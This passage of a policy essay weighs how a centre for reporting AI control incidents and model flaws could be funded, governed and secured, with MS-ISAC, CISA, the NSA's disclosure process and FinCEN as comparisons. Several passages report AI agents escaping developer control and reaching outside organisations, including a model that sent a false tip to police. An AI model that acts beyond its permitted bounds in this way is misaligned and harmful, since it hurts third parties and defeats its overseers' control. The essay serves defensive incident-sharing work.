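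A developer that reports to CAISSI or the NSA, as the agencies suggest, may lose the protection from lawsuits that CISA 2015 gives to information sent through Homeland Security's channels. The guidance also does not discuss legal privilege. National Law Review suggests that lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate to preserve privilege.

All ten practices are voluntary, and no public record appears to show which developers follow them. National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A victim's lawyer could cite the guidance in court against a developer that ignored it and then lost control of an agent.

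The guidance is less useful to the victims. The Mitiga executive who criticised it in TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His company sells services to such organisations, but his advice is practical. He recommends that they keep their own records of what agents do in their systems, store them where the agents can't reach them, and retain them for long enough. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would no longer have had records of either incident by then.

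## Who can be trusted to run the centre?

The centre's host will hold reports that could embarrass the members who sent them and help anyone who stole them. Before sending such reports, members would need to believe that the host will still have money and staff in five years, wants the reports only to get flaws fixed, won't favour the members who pay most, and can keep secrets. No candidate host does well on all four.

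| Possible host | Stable support | Single purpose | Independence from members | Safety of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Fees survive budget cuts, but a big payer can leave | Members also compete with each other | Weak | Depends on what members will spend |
| Civilian agency such as CISA | Weak since 2025 | Good, if it has no power to punish | Fairly good | Foreign spies already target it |
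| Testing institute such as CAISSI | Small budget, frequent changes of director | Its department also promotes industry | Needs developers' permission to test | Better if it keeps few files |
| NSA | Probably the strongest | May want to use flaws itself | Good | Strong defences, but it has lost hacking tools |
| Independent non-profit | Depends on grants, contracts or fees | Good | Depends on who pays | Probably the smallest security budget |

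### Money and staff

MS-ISAC, the centre that shares cyber threat information among American state and local governments, lost most of its members within a year of losing its federal money. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it. According to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), federal support began in 2005 and paid for free services for members, such as a security operations centre. In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the non-profit. CISA (2025) called this the "planned end" of an agreement and promised state and local governments grants, free tools and expertise instead. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) calls it an abrupt cancellation. Both descriptions may be fair, since an agreement can expire on schedule even if its users expected a renewal.

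MS-ISAC began charging fees. Eight months after the funding stopped, it had lost dozens of states and more than 10,000 local jurisdictions, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In mid-June 2026, it had 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local jurisdictions, having lost at least three-quarters of its local members. MS-ISAC says it still collects enough data to produce good intelligence, but towns that can't afford the fee no longer get its services. An AI centre funded by fees could likewise keep the large developers but lose hospitals and academics.

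Grants did not immediately fill the gap. The Federal Emergency Management Agency at first barred states from spending federal cyber grants on MS-ISAC's services. In July 2026 it allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle services, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). MS-ISAC's operator, the Center for Internet Security, has since announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants can also pay for membership.

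CISA shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in December, a fall of 28 per cent, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that members of CISA's red teams were among those who left. In early 2026, someone in industry who used to meet regularly with the agency's top officials said they could no longer get a response (CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*).

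The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut CISA's funding by about $700 million and remove some 900 more jobs, and the White House accused the agency of censorship, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The administration then changed direction. In June the homeland security secretary said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people, and on 25 November the White House announced that it had waived hiring limits. By then CISA had added more than 200 staff and expected over 400 more (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). Replacing staff is slow, however, and in September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearances, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

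Advisory bodies have proved even easier to remove. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, was a group of officials and private experts who investigated major cyber incidents. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed all its members while they were investigating how Chinese state hackers had got into American telephone networks. The board was created under an executive order, so the department did not need Congress's consent to dismiss them.

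Two months later DHS disbanded the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which let companies and officials discuss threats in closed meetings. Experts and infrastructure operators objected (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived on 1 July 2026, nearly 16 months later. It can include councils for single sectors, several sectors, industry and regions (EIN Presswire, *CISA announces new advisory body to improve federal efforts in cybersecurity*). Its authority expires after two years unless the DHS secretary extends it (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). A company deciding in early 2028 whether to share sensitive information therefore could not be sure the forum would still exist that autumn.

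The usual remedy is to write the body and its budget into law. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill that would give MS-ISAC $50 million a year from the 2027 financial year and require CISA to win back lost members, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. He says the programme used to serve 19,000 organisations and communities for free.

A statute would help by making an AI centre hard to abolish, but it would not protect the centre from cuts. Congress created CISA by law in 2018, and the agency still lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025. An AI centre would be safer with several sources of money and a reserve. If it cost $30 million a year, got half of that from Congress and held $15 million in reserve, it could lose all its federal funding and still run unchanged for a year while it looked for other funders.

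### An agency with its own use for a flaw

The NSA probably has the steadiest support of any American host, but it also breaks into foreign computers, which is easier when flaws go unrepaired. The government decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017.

An agency that discovers an undisclosed flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either keeping it secret or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to their work and whether they agree with the recommendation. If the agencies disagree and can't settle it themselves, the decision goes to a board that includes the CIA and the departments of defence, homeland security, justice, state, commerce, energy and the treasury.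 The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

The agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and criminal investigations. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they must reconsider that decision every year.

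The government does seem to disclose some flaws through the annual review. In its first public figures, it said it had disclosed 39 in 2023, 10 of which had come up for review in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether 39 was most of them. Under the charter, agreements with foreign or private partners can also restrict what the government may disclose, which could cover a flaw that a contractor sold on condition of secrecy.

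The best-known example of the danger of keeping flaws secret predates the charter. According to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations had still not installed the patch in May, when attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

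Flaws in AI models fit this process badly. The charter does not count the "misuse of available device features" as a vulnerability, and Alder's prompting method could be described that way. An intelligence agency that learned of the method could perhaps keep it for use against a foreign company's chatbot without any board reviewing the decision.

The remedy is a rule that the centre may use reports only to get flaws fixed, and that staff who conduct intelligence operations may not see them. Britain's safeguard is weaker. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the centre's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees GCHQ's decisions on whether to keep flaws secret. This gives defenders a senior voice, but few people outside can check how often the decisions favour them. An AI centre would be easier to trust if it were hosted outside an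 intelligence agency than if it sat inside one and promised to restrict access to reports.

### A promoter or a police officer

Conflicts of purpose also arise outside intelligence agencies. CAISI, the government's testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American companies sell their products. If CAISI found that a leading American model was unsafe, its report could help foreign competitors, and officials elsewhere in the department would have a reason to want it softened. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

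Congress has dealt with this problem before, at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics said the commission put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Aviation shows why such a change may not be enough. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote flying in 1996, but the agency still depended on Boeing's employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a House committee later found that the FAA's oversight had failed. Separation would do little for CAISSI unless it had enough experts of its own.

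A law-enforcement role may also discourage developers from reporting. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) receives confidential reports from banks and shares them with law enforcement, so the two roles can evidently coexist. But the law requires banks to file those reports, which mostly describe suspicious customers. A developer that reports a control incident is describing its own conduct, often with no duty to report it.

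The Super Intelligence Force has both kinds of conflict. The director of national intelligence chairs it, as EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* notes, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it. The remedy with the best record is to have another organisation collect the reports, as the FAA did when it asked NASA to run aviation's reporting system. The Force could likewise let a separate body hold the reports and pass on only what the Force's members need.

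### Who pays and who sits on the board

An independent host needs funding, and its funders may want something in return. In September 2026, a year after its federal funding ended, MS-ISAC's operator announced a pilot in which state and local bodies will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. The operator and OpenAI will turn the lessons into guidance (Center for Internet Security, 2026). The announcement does not say who pays. The pilot may well help towns that have no security staff, and nothing suggests it has affected MS-ISAC's warnings. But if an AI centre's members came to rely on one developer's model, its staff would find it awkward to publish an advisory about that model.

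Large firms also tend to write the rules, because they have time to attend the first meetings. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure launched in February 2026 with nine founding members, including AT&T, JPMorganChase and Mastercard, and has a tiered membership. It says it will involve existing sector bodies and government partners, but a small utility that joins later will have had no part in designing it.

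An AI centre could limit its dependence on any one firm by capping each member's share of the budget. If six developers split a $30 million budget equally, each could threaten to withdraw $5 million. If fees followed revenue and the largest developer paid 40 per cent, that firm could threaten to withdraw $12 million. A 10 per cent cap would reduce the most any member could withdraw to $3 million. The six developers could then pay at most 60 per cent of the budget, so the centre would have to raise the rest from insurers, companies that use AI, or Congress.

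The board needs similar limits. Suppose it had eleven seats: four for developers, three for organisations that use their models, two for independent researchers and two for government. No group could win a vote alone. Directors would still have to stay out of decisions about their own employer or its closest rivals.

The Cyber Safety Review Board offers some evidence that a mixed board can be blunt. In April 2024 it reported on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service, blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, and called the company's security culture inadequate. It did so even though the federal government is one of Microsoft's biggest customers and some of the board's members came from the technology industry. Nine months later DHS had dismissed all the board's members. A mixed board on an AI centre would therefore need fixed terms and protection from removal without cause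 to stay independent when its findings are unwelcome.

The right to exclude members matters as much as the right to vote. Developers that barred a competitor from receiving warnings would also hurt the competitor's customers, and might face an antitrust claim. The centre could publish its grounds for exclusion, such as leaking a restricted report, and let someone with no competing product hear appeals.

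Outside audit is the other common proposal. An auditor could check whether members who pay more get warnings earlier, or whether staff rewrite advisories after a developer complains. CISA's experience suggests that audits are better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. When the inspector general looked again after the critical 2024 audit of CISA's automated sharing programme, the agency still hadn't finished planning for the programme's future. In August 2026 five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to examine what the staff cuts had done to CISA's services, more than a year after most of the damage was done. An AI centre should have to answer each audit publicly by a fixed date.

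### A store worth robbing

On 24 November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to what it called "a limited subset of its systems". It took some systems offline as a precaution. It has not said who was responsible or which systems they reached, and has not confirmed whether they took any data, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026).

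The FBI's director has confirmed an investigation into a hack of the National Crime Information Center database, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *String of US Federal Breaches Widens* (2026). After reports of a breach at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ODNI said that no critical capabilities or classified systems had been disrupted. Nobody has publicly established a link between these incidents.

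FinCEN is a fair comparison for an AI centre because firms send it information they would not want anyone else to read. The incident also interrupted FinCEN's work, and the agency gave firms until 30 December to make certain filings due from 18 November onwards. Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026) infers from the extension order that the disruption seems to have hit one of the channels banks use to submit reports. FinCEN's telephone hotline continued to work. An AI centre would need a similar backup, because an attacker might do enough harm by shutting down its intake system during an incident, even without stealing anything.

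A theft from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how attackers can use a store of unfixed flaws. In September 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read about 185 restricted entries in its bug database, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those when the intruder saw them, but the other ten were still open, and the intruder used one to attack Firefox users. The danger came from a small part of the database, so a centre that repaired flaws faster would hold fewer that a thief could use.

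Splitting the storage would help too. The centre could encrypt the full description of each attack and divide the key among three organisations, so that any two could unlock the file together but one alone could not. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking into any one of them. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least two parts of the key is:

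3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

That is about a seventh of the risk of keeping the whole key in one place. The centre could also still open its files if one organisation went offline. But the calculation is wrong if all three use the same faulty software, or if one employee can access two of them. A centre should choose key-holders with different systems and different staff. It should also delete the full method once developers have fixed the flaw, unless testers still need it to check later versions.

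A little evidence suggests that keeping encryption keys separate from the data works. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA said that the files were encrypted, that the intruders did not have access to the keys, and that it had found no sign of stolen data. This account comes from the agency that was breached, but it is at least an example of the safeguard being tested by a real attack.

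### Who could join

The centre could let anyone report a flaw while limiting who receives the details. Many arguments about membership fail to separate reporting from receiving. A teenager, a rival government or a company with poor security could each submit a true report, and the centre could check it without sending them anything back.

Open-weight developers should receive warnings, because their models can share flaws with everyone else's. But when Dogwood, the imaginary open-weight developer in the sample advisory, publishes a repaired version, anyone can compare it with the old one and may work out what changed. If Alder, Birch and Cedar haven't finished their own repairs, this could help attackers find the same flaw in their models. The four could agree on a common release date, but Dogwood's users would then stay exposed until the slowest firm was ready. The centre should therefore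 limit how long the release can be delayed.

Foreign developers are subject to their own governments' laws. If Dogwood were Chinese, China's 48-hour rule for reporting software vulnerabilities might apply to the centre's notice, though it is unclear whether the rule covers flaws in a language model. If it does, Chinese officials could learn of the flaw while the American companies were still repairing it. The centre could warn Dogwood last, but that would leave the people who run its model exposed for longer, and many of them may be American. As a compromise, the centre could tell Dogwood only what it needs to fix its own model, without revealing that others share the flaw. A French or Canadian developer would raise fewer security concerns, but American legal protections would not bind its regulator at home.

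Allied governments have their own testers, intelligence and victims, so a centre without them would miss much useful information. The centre would need written promises before sending them details of unrepaired flaws. They would have to agree not to use the details for spying, pass them to regulators, or release them under their own public-records laws. The unpublished American framework for reviewing models may also restrict what developers can share with foreign governments. CyberScoop reports that CISA has effectively closed the division that coordinated with them.

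Much of the benefit would not require any of those promises. A list of duty officers in each allied government would cost very little to maintain, and could have sped up the Medicare warning. The centre could use it to warn a foreign victim without revealing how anyone's model works.
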